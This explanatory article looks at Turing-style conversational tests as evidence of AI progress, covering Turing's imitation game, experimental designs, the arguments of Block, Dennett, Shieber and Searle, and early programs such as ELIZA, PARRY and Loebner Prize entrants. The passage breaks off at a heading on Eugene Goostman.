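# Turing-style conversational tests and wagers as evidence of AI progress

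## What is a Turing-style test, and what could it be evidence of?

In a Turing-style test, a human judge converses by text or speech with an unseen party, then says whether that party is a person or a machine. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the original in 1950 to avoid the question of whether machines can think. Researchers and contest organisers have run many versions since, and some people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, have bet money on when a machine would pass. Interest rose again in the 2020s, when large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce language, began to pass some versions.

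### Turing's imitation game

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) starts with a game played by three people. A man (player A) and a woman (player B) sit apart from a judge, whom Turing called the interrogator. The judge knows them only as X and Y, asks them questions, and then has to say which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the judge, and the woman tries to help. If X is the man and the judge asks how long X's hair is, he might describe a woman's haircut. The woman can say that she is the real woman, but this doesn't help, since the man can type the same thing.

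Then a machine takes the man's part. Turing asked whether the judge would go wrong as often as in the game between the man and the woman, and offered this question as a replacement for "Can machines think?", which he considered "too meaningless to deserve discussion". Read literally, the passage could mean that the machine must pretend to be a woman. Graham Oppy and David Dowe, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, side with the commentators who think Turing wanted the machine to pass for a human being of either sex, because the rest of his paper and his other writings of the time support that reading. Later experimenters have mostly used this version.

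The judge and the witness, as the party being questioned is usually called, communicate only by typed messages, ideally over a teleprinter. Turing wanted to separate intellectual abilities from physical ones, so that nobody would mark a machine down for lacking skin or a voice. Typed messages can still cover almost any subject that people can put into words. Turing's own sample questions ask for a sonnet (which the witness declines to write), a chess move and a sum. The witness takes about thirty seconds to add 34957 to 70764 and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. *Normality and the Turing Test* (Kabbach, 2025) argues that mistakes are essential to the test because it targets ordinary rather than exceptional intelligence, so a machine that never made any would give itself away.

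Turing did not specify the number of games or the length of the conversation, and the philosopher Diane Proudfoot notes in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science that he did not say there had to be a time limit. He was slightly more specific about the judges. In his 1950 paper he mentions an "average interrogator" and imagines several interrogators, with statistics on how often they are right. Kabbach takes "average interrogator" to mean the pooled verdict of many judges, not one typical person. In a 1952 BBC radio discussion, Turing added that the judges should not be experts on machines. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) applied this strictly, excluding computer science and philosophy students from its computer game.

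Turing also left people arguing about what counts as winning. Taken literally, his wording means that a machine passes when judges err about it as often as they err about the man and the woman, so experimenters have to run the man–woman game too. Temtsin and colleagues ran both games at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, 37 times each, with no time limit. Judges picked out the computer, which ran the language model GPT-4-Turbo, in 36 games, but told the man from the woman in only 16 (43%). Many other experimenters skip the man–woman game and use 50%, the score expected from guessing. The two standards may be nearly equivalent, since Temtsin and colleagues could not distinguish their 43% from chance, but with so few games the true figure could be anywhere from about 28% to 59%. A third standard, 70%, comes from a forecast.

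### The forecast for the year 2000

Before answering objections, Turing wrote that he believed people would be able, in about fifty years, to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits (some 125 megabytes) to play the game so well that an average judge who asked questions for five minutes would have at most a 70% chance of telling correctly which witness was the machine. The judge would therefore be wrong at least three times in ten.

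Turing's figure of 30% of judges fooled for five minutes is a prediction about how far programmers would have got by roughly the year 2000. He did not write that a machine which achieves this can think, or that it has passed anything. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) also distinguish the forecast from the criterion in *Who are you?*, and Oppy and Dowe treat the percentage, the minutes and the number of exchanges as adjustable settings that the forecast happens to fix. In 1952 Turing predicted that a machine would need at least a hundred years to succeed in his unrestricted test, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier forecast if he already regarded 30% in five minutes as success.

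Contest organisers used the figure as a pass mark anyway. At an event in 2014, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, fooled 33% of the judges, and the organisers announced that it had passed the Turing test. Temtsin and colleagues trace the announcement to a misreading of the forecast.

### One witness or two

In a two-party test, the judge talks to one witness and says whether it is human. In a three-party test, the judge talks to one human and one machine at the same time and says which is the human. Turing described the three-party design in 1950 and the two-party design, with a jury of judges, in 1952.

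A natural measure for the three-party test is the win rate, the share of games in which the judge picks the machine as the human. If the judge cannot tell them apart, the win rate will be about 50%. The judge must label one participant human and the other machine, so a general tendency to be suspicious or trusting does not affect the score. A two-party test has no such baseline, because the result depends on how ready the judge is to say "machine". Turing thought that jurors who dreaded being taken in might answer "machine" every time without proper consideration. Such jurors would catch every machine without any skill, while trusting jurors would make any program look good. Interpreting a two-party result therefore requires knowing how often the same judges call real people human.

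Including a human witness also makes the test harder for the machine. A judge with a single witness can compare it only with a general idea of how people type, and people type so differently that a program may pass by resembling some of them. With two witnesses, the judge can put the same question to both and compare the answers. The human witness is also trying to help the judge recognise which one is human.

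Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, tested one small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, in both designs with paid online participants. They ran each design with and without a persona prompt, which is a set of instructions for the model on what sort of person to pretend to be and how to write. In their prompt, they asked for sarcasm, hesitation and the occasional typo.

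| Share of judges who identified the machine | One chat | Two chats |
|---|---|---|
| Without a persona prompt | 68% (28 of 41) | 93% (27 of 29) |
| With a persona prompt | 44% (18 of 41) | 71% (22 of 31) |

With its persona, the program easily met the 70% threshold in Turing's forecast in one design and narrowly missed it in the other. The difference can't be attributed to the second witness alone, because the two-chat design also had longer conversations (five minutes instead of two), a bonus for judges and human witnesses when the judge answered correctly, and a short quiz to screen out inattentive participants. In the one-chat design, every witness was a machine, so "accuracy" is just the share of judges who answered "machine", which could reflect either skill or general suspicion. The experiment shows that these changes together matter a great deal, but not how much each contributes.

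However, Temtsin and colleagues point out that in the short three-party experiments, where two witnesses share a five-minute game, each faces less questioning than a lone witness would. Fewer questions give the machine fewer chances to make a mistake. The three-party test is harder provided that the judge has enough time with each witness.

(What about a win rate well above 50%? Rahimov and colleagues take it as a sign of a badly run experiment, on the ground that a machine cannot be more human than a human. There is another possibility, though. Judges in such a case can tell the witnesses apart, and they attach the labels the wrong way round, which may mean only that they have a mistaken idea of how people write.)

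### Four conclusions from a pass

When a machine passes, by whatever standard, people draw at least four different conclusions: that it thinks, that it has human-level general ability, that AI has progressed since the last test, or that it can pass for a person. Writers often shift between these conclusions, which need quite different evidence.

The conclusion Turing had in view was that the machine thinks. As Proudfoot reads him, doing well in the game is sufficient for thinking but not necessary, so a machine that fails may still think. Oppy and Dowe give the example of a machine that refuses to lie on moral grounds, which would lose as soon as a judge asked whether it was a machine. They also argue that, on the best reading of Turing, a pass raises the probability of intelligence without proving it, and raises it more when the games are long and numerous and the human players are skilled.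 Concluding that a machine thinks also requires some view of what thinking is, which the games can't provide however many are played.

Human-level general ability means being able to do what people can do across a wide range of tasks. Someone could accept that a machine has this ability and still deny that it thinks. A conversation can in principle touch on anything, but judges choose the questions, and many of them make small talk, which samples little of that range. Weather was the most common topic in Rahimov and colleagues' 31 two-chat conversations with the persona-prompted model, accounting for 11 of them. A five-minute chat about the weather is not strong evidence of human-level intelligence. Rahimov and colleagues would like future judges to ask for much more, such as websites, presentations and working code. They think a machine that held up through long and varied sessions of that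 sort would provide strong evidence of human-level intelligence, at least for work done on a computer.

A claim of progress compares an earlier result with a later one, and it holds only if the test stayed the same. Rahimov and colleagues found that their judges' accuracy differed by 27 points between the one-chat and two-chat designs, with the same model and persona prompt. If two teams had published those results two years apart, readers might well have attributed the difference to a change in AI.

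The last conclusion, that the machine can pass for a person, is closest to what the judges do. Cameron Jones, a cognitive scientist whose experiments include a three-party test that a language model passed, draws it in UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*. Jones says people who meet strangers online should be much less confident that they are talking to a human. Judges in an experiment, however, have been warned that a machine may be present, and people reading messages at home usually have not. This suggests that a test may understate how easily a program would deceive people elsewhere. But a program that deceives a judge for five minutes might not deceive someone for a month.

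### How much a pass should change a belief

Validity is the technical term for the degree to which a test's result supports the conclusion drawn from it. Calling a test valid is meaningless unless we say which conclusion it supports. A bathroom scale, for example, is a valid test of weight but a poor test of health.

The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is the probability of a result if some claim is true, divided by the probability of the same result if the claim is false. To update a belief, one multiplies the odds by it:

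odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and the further the ratio is from 1 in either direction, the stronger the evidence.

Suppose, with invented figures, that systems with human-level general ability ("capable" systems) pass a certain test 60% of the time and other systems pass it 30% of the time. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.3 = 2, so it doubles the odds that the system is capable. A failure has a ratio of 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57, so it cuts the odds by a little under half. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the system is capable (odds of 1 to 4) should move to about 33% after a pass or 12.5% after a failure. Either change is significant, but the person should still be far from certain.

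The same test could instead be used to support the claim that a system can pass for a person in a short text chat. Systems that can do this might pass 90% of the time and the others 5%. A pass would then multiply the odds by 18, raising the same 20% to about 82%. A test can thus be weak evidence for one of the four conclusions and strong evidence for another, so people can't settle whether "the Turing test" is any good until they say which conclusion they mean.

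Repeating the test can strengthen weak evidence if incapable systems pass only by luck. Oppy and Dowe point out that enough long games against different skilled opponents can make a lucky pass as improbable as one likes. In the invented example, if each test is also independent of the last, two passes multiply the odds by 4 and five passes by 32. But suppose that 30% of incapable systems have a trick that works on these judges every time, such as a persona that excuses ignorance, and that 60% of capable systems also pass every time. Any system that passes once will then pass again, so the ratio stays at 2 however often anyone repeats the test. Only judges or questions that defeat the trick would raise it.

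## Why might conversation be good evidence of intelligence?

Much of the case for Turing-style tests rests on the judge's freedom to change the kind of question at any moment, because a trick that works on one kind usually fails on another. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) puts the underlying argument in two steps. First, a machine that passes can reply sensibly to what people say to it. Second, anything that can do this is intelligent, meaning able to think or reason at all, not cleverer than somebody else. Most of the dispute is about the second step.

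### Questions on any subject

Turing remarked that questions and answers suit "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour" that a judge might wish to include. A judge who suspects that a program plays superb chess but can do nothing else can therefore test this by asking about another subject, such as cooking.

The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson objected in a 1949 lecture, before Turing's paper appeared, that a machine might talk well about everything without having any thoughts or feelings. He would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing replied that, taken to the extreme, this view means the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and the only way to be sure that another person thinks is to be that person. Instead of arguing about this with everyone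 we meet, we follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks" and rely on what people say and do.

Turing pointed out that examiners already play a version of his game when they use an oral examination to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". He imagined examining a machine that has written a sonnet with Shakespeare's opening line about a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine says that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Dickens's Mr Pickwick would hardly mind the comparison. The machine answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas.

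Jefferson had called making a machine signal emotions artificially "an easy contrivance." Turing took this phrase to cover devices such as a recording of someone reading a sonnet, and he doubted that Jefferson would use it of a machine that kept up answers like these. The follow-up questions make the difference, because the examiner makes up each one after hearing the previous answer, whereas a sonnet can be recorded in advance.

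Turing's reply defends behaviour well as evidence about minds, but it does not show that the same behaviour should count for as much in a machine as in a person. We have more to go on with other people, since they have brains like ours and learned to talk much as we did. An examiner assumes that the student can think and tests only how well the student understands sonnets, whereas the dispute about the machine is whether it understands anything. Turing accepted that some mystery about consciousness remained, but he did not think anyone had to solve it before answering his question about the game.

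Shieber illustrates the disagreement with two kinds of faking. A boy can fake a cold to get out of school, because a cold is an infection and coughing is only a symptom. But suppose someone talks to you for an hour in perfect Italian, and a friend then says he isn't fluent and is faking it to win a scholarship. The friend's claim would be silly, because speaking like that is what fluency is. People who accept the test think intelligence is like fluency, and people who reject it think it's like a cold.

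### Dennett's quick probe

Even if conversation can reach any subject, a judge has time for only a few questions. In *Can Machines Think?*, a chapter first published in 1985, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2004) explains how a few questions could still reveal a lot by comparing the test to a quick way of identifying great cities. A city counts as great if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a particular French fish dish for lunch. The fish dish isn't what makes a city great, but a city that has all four things almost certainly has thousands of others that the visitor didn't check.

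Questions in conversation can work in the same way, because ordinary sentences depend on much unstated knowledge. Dennett borrows an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The committee denied the group a parade permit because they advocated violence." "They" means the group, but changing "advocated" to "feared" makes it mean the committee. Grammar doesn't settle which is meant, so a reader has to know something about committees, demonstrations and what each side is likely to want. A judge who asks who "they" are is therefore testing some knowledge of politics, and the next question could test knowledge of something else.

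Dennett recognises that a small town could pass the city test by hiring some musicians, athletes and a cook and borrowing a Rembrandt. This works only because the town knows in advance what the test requires. If visitors could ask for anything, the easiest way to satisfy them all would be to become a great city.

Dennett therefore warned that the test loses its power when people restrict the subjects or the manner of questioning. One of his examples was PARRY, a program that imitated a paranoid patient and that psychiatrists questioned much as they would have questioned a patient. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum responded with a mocking letter in 1974. He claimed to have a model of an autistic child who did not respond to anyone, and it needed no computer, only an electric typewriter that sat and hummed. He said experts couldn't distinguish its transcripts from real ones, but passing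 this test was no achievement because silence counted as a good answer.

Dennett's claim is partly a prediction that whatever does well in an unrestricted game will also do well at other things. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for a related prediction. Nine LLMs played imitation games against each other, without human judges. In each game, one model acted as judge and had to say whether it was talking to another copy of itself or to a different model pretending to be it. The scores sorted the models consistently with standard benchmarks, although the judges used no fixed list of questions.

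The models could have succeeded at imitation by copying each other's style, but the pattern was broadly stable when the experimenters told judges to ignore style and ask substantive questions. The judges also asked about science, mathematics and logic more often than human judges do in ordinary Turing-style tests. The result therefore supports Dennett's view for tests that meet his condition, that judges ask hard and varied questions. It is weaker evidence about tests based on small talk.

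### Block's table of conversations

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that even perfect conversation does not guarantee intelligence. He made the conversational test as strong as he could before arguing against it. He removed the judge, who might be gullible or prejudiced, and assumed that we can somehow define what counts as a sensible reply. He also required the machine to be able to reply sensibly to anything anyone might say, not only to what a judge happened to ask.

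He then described a machine that meets this standard. An enormous team of programmers writes down every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one side's remarks make sense. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might give the answers that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. The machine needs only the list and a way to search it:

1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
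3. The judge types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It continues like this until the hour is over.

Every reply the machine gives is sensible, because the programmers wrote it for exactly that point in the conversation. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block thinks the machine itself "has the intelligence of a toaster".

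He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once, black against the first and white against the second, and does brilliantly against both. The man waits for the first grandmaster to move, plays that move against the second, and copies the second grandmaster's reply in his game with the first. Once we learn how he does it, we stop treating his games as evidence that he is good at chess.

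Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. His claim is only that looking things up in a list, however long, isn't enough. He allows for intelligent Martians whose minds work very differently from ours. He also accepts that people might build an intelligent machine by giving it ways to learn and solve problems, in which case the intelligence would belong to the machine and not to its makers.

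That seems logically right. Such a table involves no contradiction, so perfect conversation does not entail thought. Whether this possibility should worry someone who has just watched a real machine pass depends on whether such a table could actually exist.

### The size of the table

Suppose that the judge can make any of 1,000 remarks at each turn. The table needs 1,000 replies for the first turn. For the second turn it needs a reply to each of 1,000 remarks after each of the 1,000 possible openings, which makes a million. Each further turn multiplies the number by 1,000, so by the twentieth turn the table needs

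1,000<sup>20</sup> = 10<sup>60</sup>

entries. This is roughly ten billion times the number of atoms in the Earth, and 1,000 is a very low estimate of the number of things that a person might say next. Block himself mentions an estimate for an hour's conversation of 10<sup>1500</sup> possible strings of sentences, although it relies on a figure for meaningful sentences that he calls utterly arbitrary.

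The numbers fall quickly if the conversation is short or the judge predictable:

| Judge's turns | Possible remarks each turn | Replies needed for the last turn |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 10<sup>60</sup> |
| 20 | 10 | 10<sup>20</sup> |
| 5 | 1,000 | 10<sup>15</sup> |
| 5 | 10 | 100,000 |

Arithmetic also supports Dennett's warning about restricted tests. When organisers limit the topics or the time, or the judges all ask the same things, memorisation becomes practical, because a patient team could write 100,000 replies.

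The machine's size did not trouble Block, because he was attacking the idea that being intelligent simply means being able to converse sensibly, and a definition fails if an exception is even logically possible. Dennett had suggested to him at a conference in 1978 that the definition could require sensible replies without an explosion in the amount of searching. Block answered that this concedes his main point, because it adds a condition on what goes on inside the machine. Both can be right, since Block has shown that the definition needs an internal condition, but any machine small enough to build may have to satisfy that condition anyway.

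### A pass as an interactive proof

Shieber grants that the table machine is conceivable, so passing the test can't logically prove intelligence. But he thinks a pass can come very close to proving the presence of what Block says is missing. He borrows the idea of an interactive proof from computer science, in which a verifier asks a prover unpredictable questions that the prover could answer reliably only if the claim were true. In an ordinary proof, the verifier just checks reasoning that the prover has written out.

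One such proof concerns networks of points and lines. The prover claims that two large networks have different structures, meaning that you can't turn one into the other by moving its points around. Checking this directly could take the verifier far too long. Instead, the verifier secretly picks one of the two networks, scrambles the positions of its points and asks the prover which one it came from. If the structures differ, a sufficiently powerful prover can always tell. If they are the same, the scrambled network fits both, and the prover can only guess. A lying prover survives one round half the time, ten rounds about one time in a thousand and twenty rounds about one time in a million, so a run of correct answers soon gives the verifier very strong evidence for the claim, though not a logical proof.

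The same reasoning can apply to a general ability. Imagine throwing darts at random at a board that is partly red. If 75 out of 100 darts land on red, it would be surprising if red covered less than half of the board. Shieber treats every possible question as a point on the board and every question that the machine can answer well as red. Suppose that the machine could answer no more than half of all questions, and that judges draw *k* questions at random. Then the chance that it answers more than three quarters of them well is less than

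e<sup>−*k*/16</sup>

For 100 questions this is about 1 in 500, and for 1,000 it is about 1 in 10<sup>27</sup>. The formula greatly overestimates the probability for small samples. With ten questions it gives 54%, but an exact calculation gives about 5%, so even a short test with random questions would be fairly informative.

Judges do not draw their questions at random from everything someone could ask, though. If they keep to small talk, asking 1,000 questions will only make a conclusion about small talk more certain. Shieber presents interactive proof as an analogy, not as a formal description of the test. The analogy is weak here because the verifier in a real interactive proof follows a procedure that mathematicians have designed to catch a cheat.

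The argument has another gap, because Block's table has the general ability and would answer random questions perfectly. Shieber excludes the table because of its size, and in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) he calculates how long a conversation a table could handle. He assumes that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries about 5 bits of information, or almost 17 bits a second. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible conversations, so the table has to double in size about 17 times for every second of the test.

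No physical table of stored replies could be large enough for a long conversation. Shieber imagines one that fills a sphere nearly seven billion light years in radius, his rough estimate for the universe, with one bit in every Planck volume (a cube about 10<sup>−35</sup> metres across). It would run out after 37 seconds of conversation, and making the radius ten times larger would add only 0.6 seconds. Answers from such a table would also take too long to arrive, since they could travel no faster than light, and allowing for that lowers the limit to about 27 seconds. A table a mile in radius, with a terabit in every cubic centimetre, would run out in less than six seconds.

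So if a machine converses sensibly for several minutes with judges who might say anything, it isn't a complete table. In terms of the likelihood ratio, Block's machine adds nothing to the probability that an unintelligent system passes, because nobody can build one. (Block does suggest that matter might turn out to be infinitely divisible, which would remove the limit on storage. It's hard to see why that should affect anyone's opinion of an actual computer.)

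This does not establish that whatever passes is intelligent. Shieber claims only that Block's argument fails to show otherwise, and leaves open whether another argument might succeed. Block also mentions a more practical machine combining a fairly small number of stored conversations with a bag of tricks. It wouldn't have to be perfect, since people in long tests get bored, misread questions and ramble. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) requires that the table be exhaustive and not depend on "some vaguely imagined set of tricks". This seems fair, because we can be sure that an exhaustive table would pass, since it covers every case, but we can only find out whether a bag of tricks would pass by trying it on judges.

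### Are language models compressed tables?

Critics sometimes describe large language models as programs that retrieve and recombine what people have already written. If that were all they did, they would be similar to Block's machine but small enough to build. Shieber's calculation doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to tables that store every conversation in full.

A model can't simply be looking up whole conversations. Suppose its training text contained ten trillion (10<sup>13</sup>) words. Even if every word were a complete conversation, the text would include only one in 10<sup>47</sup> of the conversations in the 20-turn example. After a few turns with an inventive judge, the model is almost certainly in a conversation that nobody has had before, so it must have some procedure for producing replies in new cases.

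Calling the procedure "compression" doesn't tell us how good it is. A table of the sums of all pairs of whole numbers below 100,000 has ten billion entries. One program could compress the table by keeping only the rule for addition, and that program can add. Another could store a million of the sums and answer every question with the nearest one. It would often be slightly wrong, but a judge who didn't check the arithmetic might never notice. A language model could be more like the first program on some subjects and more like the second on others.

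Millions of people have written about the weather, so a good reply about it may depend only on resemblance to familiar text. A judge can test for this by asking for something people are unlikely to have written down, such as an explanation of cricket's rules to a beekeeper in terms of hives, and then asking what is wrong with the explanation, as in Turing's oral examination. Failure would suggest that the earlier answers depended on such resemblance, and success over many such questions would make that much less likely.

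Block's remark about puns applies here too, though less neatly. If a model repeats a joke from an internet forum, the credit should go to whoever wrote it. If it makes a new joke about something the judge said a moment ago, no programmer or forum user thought of it first. The model may still owe a great deal to the people whose writing taught it how jokes work, but human comedians also learn from other people.

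The comparison with a lookup table is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a language model's pass in a long and varied conversation. That doesn't mean the model thinks. Block believed that intelligence needs some "richness" of information processing, perhaps involving general principles of learning and problem solving, but admitted he could not say exactly what this richness was. Without a better account of it, his argument shows that a lookup table lacks intelligence but doesn't settle whether a language model has it.

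### The Chinese Room

The philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) contains an objection that would apply to any program, however compact or sophisticated. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room with a book of rules in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he follows the rules to choose which Chinese symbols to pass back. The rules are so good that the people outside take his answers for a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running a program with the same rules would do nothing that he isn't doing, so he concludes that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

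A common answer, which Searle calls "the systems reply", is that the man is only one part of a system. The whole system, including the rules and his notes, may understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle replied that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders can say that this begs the question, because if the memorised rules did produce understanding, it might belong to a second mind running on the same brain, and there is no reason to expect the English-speaking Searle to be aware of it.

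Neither side can settle this by experiment, because both expect the room to produce the same answers. Shieber calls Searle's premise an article of faith that is "too woolly to argue against". Even Block doesn't go as far as Searle. He thinks some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent, and he objects to the table machine because of its simplicity.

Searle's conclusion is about understanding, though, and his story assumes that the room can answer well. If someone passes in a question about Chinese tax law, the room returns a fluent, knowledgeable answer, which is just as useful to that person whether or not anything in the room understood it. Someone who wants to know whether a machine could do an accountant's work, or persuade a stranger to hand over their savings, can therefore leave Searle's question open, and would learn more by finding out whether any of the judges asked about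 tax.

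## How much does the result depend on the judges?

Very simple programs have fooled people since the 1960s, mostly because of what the judges believed or what the rules let them ask. A judge won't discover that a machine can't answer questions about tax, for example, if the judge never asks one or makes excuses for a bad answer.

### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, who later wrote the mocking letter about autism, developed ELIZA at MIT in the mid-1960s. He meant it as a platform for research into conversation between people and machines, as *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) explains, and did not set out to invent the chatbot. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, shows how a program could answer the sentence "It seems that you hate me":

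1. The program looks for words on its list of keywords and finds "you".
2. It tries the templates stored under "you" until one fits. The template "(anything) you (anything) me" splits the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me".
3. It drops the first part and puts the third into a stored phrase, "What makes you think I … you".

The reply is "What makes you think I hate you". The template accepts any words in the gaps, so the same rule would turn "It seems that you blorp me" into "What makes you think I blorp you".

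The largest list Weizenbaum had tried had about 50 keywords. If a sentence contained none of them, ELIZA typed something like "Please go on" or went back to an earlier remark. In his sample conversation, a woman says that her boyfriend made her come here, and much later types the word "Bullies". ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come here. ELIZA had saved an earlier sentence containing "my" and reused it when it found no keyword, though the reply looks like insight.

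Weizenbaum gave ELIZA the manner of a psychotherapist because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world. If you tell a psychiatrist that you went for a long boat ride and he says "Tell me about boats", you assume he has a reason for asking. A person who makes the same assumption about ELIZA credits the program with intelligence it lacks.

Weizenbaum reported that some users were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. He gave no figures, but he called this a striking form of Turing's test and asked what experiment would make it more rigorous. According to an often-repeated story, his secretary was outraged to learn that he could read the records of everyone's conversations with the program. She could have felt this way without believing that ELIZA was a person. The ELIZA effect is the tendency to credit a simple program with understanding because it produces humanlike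 words, and it can influence people who know they are using a computer.

### PARRY and the psychiatrists

Kenneth Colby's PARRY, the simulated paranoid patient, searched each remark for phrases it classed as hostile, friendly or neutral, and raised or lowered its settings for fear, anger and mistrust. For example, it treated "Does the Mafia know you are here?" as a threat and raised its fear setting. It then chose a reply from lists the programmers had written.

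Colby and Hilf (1972), in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews*, tested whether experts could tell the program PARRY from a real patient. Eight psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a patient by teletype. The experimenters then sent pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists and asked which interview was with the program. Of the 41 who answered, 21 were right. The experimenters repeated the test with 100 computer scientists, and 32 of the 67 who answered were right. Across both groups, 53 of 108 (49%) were right, about what guessing would give.

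(A common version of the story, which History of Information repeats, is that 33 psychiatrists read the transcripts and 48% of their identifications were correct. This seems to combine two studies. The 33 psychiatrists rated how paranoid each patient was, without knowing that a computer was involved, and the 48% belongs to the computer scientists.)

The experts did badly partly because those who knew about the program could only read the interviews, not ask questions themselves. Colby and Hilf did not tell the eight interviewers that one patient was a program, because they wanted to avoid "irrelevant questions". They accepted that PARRY would fail if experts in both psychiatry and computing did the interviewing.

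Colby's draft chapter *Validation* (1973) includes comments that the interviewers recorded during the interviews. One interviewer interpreted PARRY's failures as symptoms, though they might have exposed the program in another setting. When he asked PARRY why it had mentioned the underworld, it asked what information he had on the underworld. He called this "a kind of evasiveness about my evasiveness" and said it was common in paranoia. When a later reply did not follow from his question, he suggested that the patient had become too defensive to answer directly.

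Colby then tried a much cruder program, RANDOM-PARRY, which picked replies at random from PARRY's stock, whatever the interviewer had said. Of 69 psychiatrists who compared its transcripts with those of real patients, 34 identified the program correctly. According to *Validation*, when a poor model passes a test, "it strongly suggests the test is weak."

When Colby asked the psychiatrists to rate the replies for bizarreness, disordered thought and failure to understand language, they rated RANDOM-PARRY highest, the ordinary PARRY next and the patients lowest. But they couldn't tell from the oddness which party was the machine, because they expected patients to be odd too.

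### The Loebner Prize

Hugh Loebner set up an annual prize in 1990 for the most humanlike program. Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, describes the first contest, which he helped to referee at Boston's Computer Museum in November 1991. The organisers recruited ten judges with no special expertise in computing through a newspaper advertisement. Each judge talked to six programs and two people, ranked all eight from least to most human, and marked where they thought the machines ended and the people began.

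The prize committee thought no program had a chance in an unrestricted test, so it gave each witness a single topic and banned judges from using "trickery or guile". Dennett chaired the committee, although he had warned against such restrictions a few years earlier. Technical problems and journalists' deadlines then cut the conversations from about fifteen minutes to about seven.

Both people ranked above all the programs on average, but judges mistook a program for a person in eight of their 60 verdicts on programs. Five of those mistakes involved the winner, a program by Joseph Weintraub whose topic was "whimsical conversation" and whose methods were much like ELIZA's. When a judge replied that he couldn't say he understood the question, but that a poet's whimsy differed from most people's, the program asked how he knew this and repeated almost the whole sentence back to him.

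Shieber thought Weintraub deserved to win for finding a loophole. If a program is supposed to be whimsical, nonsense counts as success. He called the trick "PARRY's finesse", after the program whose failures had looked like paranoia. At the press conference, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked his own program. Weintraub said he would type gibberish and see whether it came back later, or ask the same question several times, but the rules did not allow either.

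Judges also mistook a person for a machine. Shieber counted three judges who took Cynthia Clay, who talked about Shakespeare, for a computer, while the organiser, Robert Epstein, counted two. At least one of them thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare. The organisers had told judges that there were at least two people, and after the equipment failures there were exactly two. So a judge who took Clay for a machine and followed the instructions had to call at least one program human. Epstein replied that this could have forced an error in only two cases, but that would still be a quarter of the eight errors.

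Limiting the topic still left the programs' task unclear. Somebody asked Clay why people called the politician Mario Cuomo "Hamlet on the Hudson", and the referees could not agree whether this was a question about Shakespeare. They suggested allowing anything you might say to a stranger on a plane. By that standard, a judge could ask whether there were many marmosets in the Washington zoo, but probably not whether there were many in Washington.

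Shieber's larger complaint was that the contest rewarded the wrong kind of work. He imagined an annual prize for human-powered flight beginning in 1492. The first winner puts big springs on his shoes, and everyone else builds bigger springs because the next contest is only a year away. After 25 years the organisers announce that there has been little progress, even though people have been studying anatomy and the flight of birds, which will eventually matter much more. Epstein had concluded from the 1991 contest that there had been little progress since ELIZA. Shieber disagreed, because he thought there had been useful research on language that had not yet produced anything able to win a conversation game, which means a test of this kind can hide progress as well as exaggerate it.

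Loebner's contest was poorly suited to measuring the state of the art because its rules kept changing, though *Intelligent Conversational Bot for Massive Online Open Courses (MOOCs)* (2016) reports that Loebner defended it for that purpose. The organisers removed the limits on topics in 1995. Judges had five minutes with each witness in 2003, at least 20 minutes with each pair from 2004 to 2007, five minutes in 2008 and 2009, and 25 minutes from 2010.

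The annual prize also went to the best program, even if all the entries were bad. Weintraub won four of the first five contests, and a later chatbot called Mitsuku won five times. Characters and strong opinions remained popular. *Human-Computer Conversation* describes the 1997 winner, CONVERSE, which talked a lot about President Clinton and narrowly beat a program posing as a 14-year-old girl marooned on a desert island. Nobody ever won the larger prizes of $25,000 and $100,000 for programs that judges could not tell from a person. In 2019, the organisers dropped the human witnesses and let the public, including schoolchildren, chat with what they knew were programs. By 2020 the contest had apparently ended.

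### Eugene Goostman

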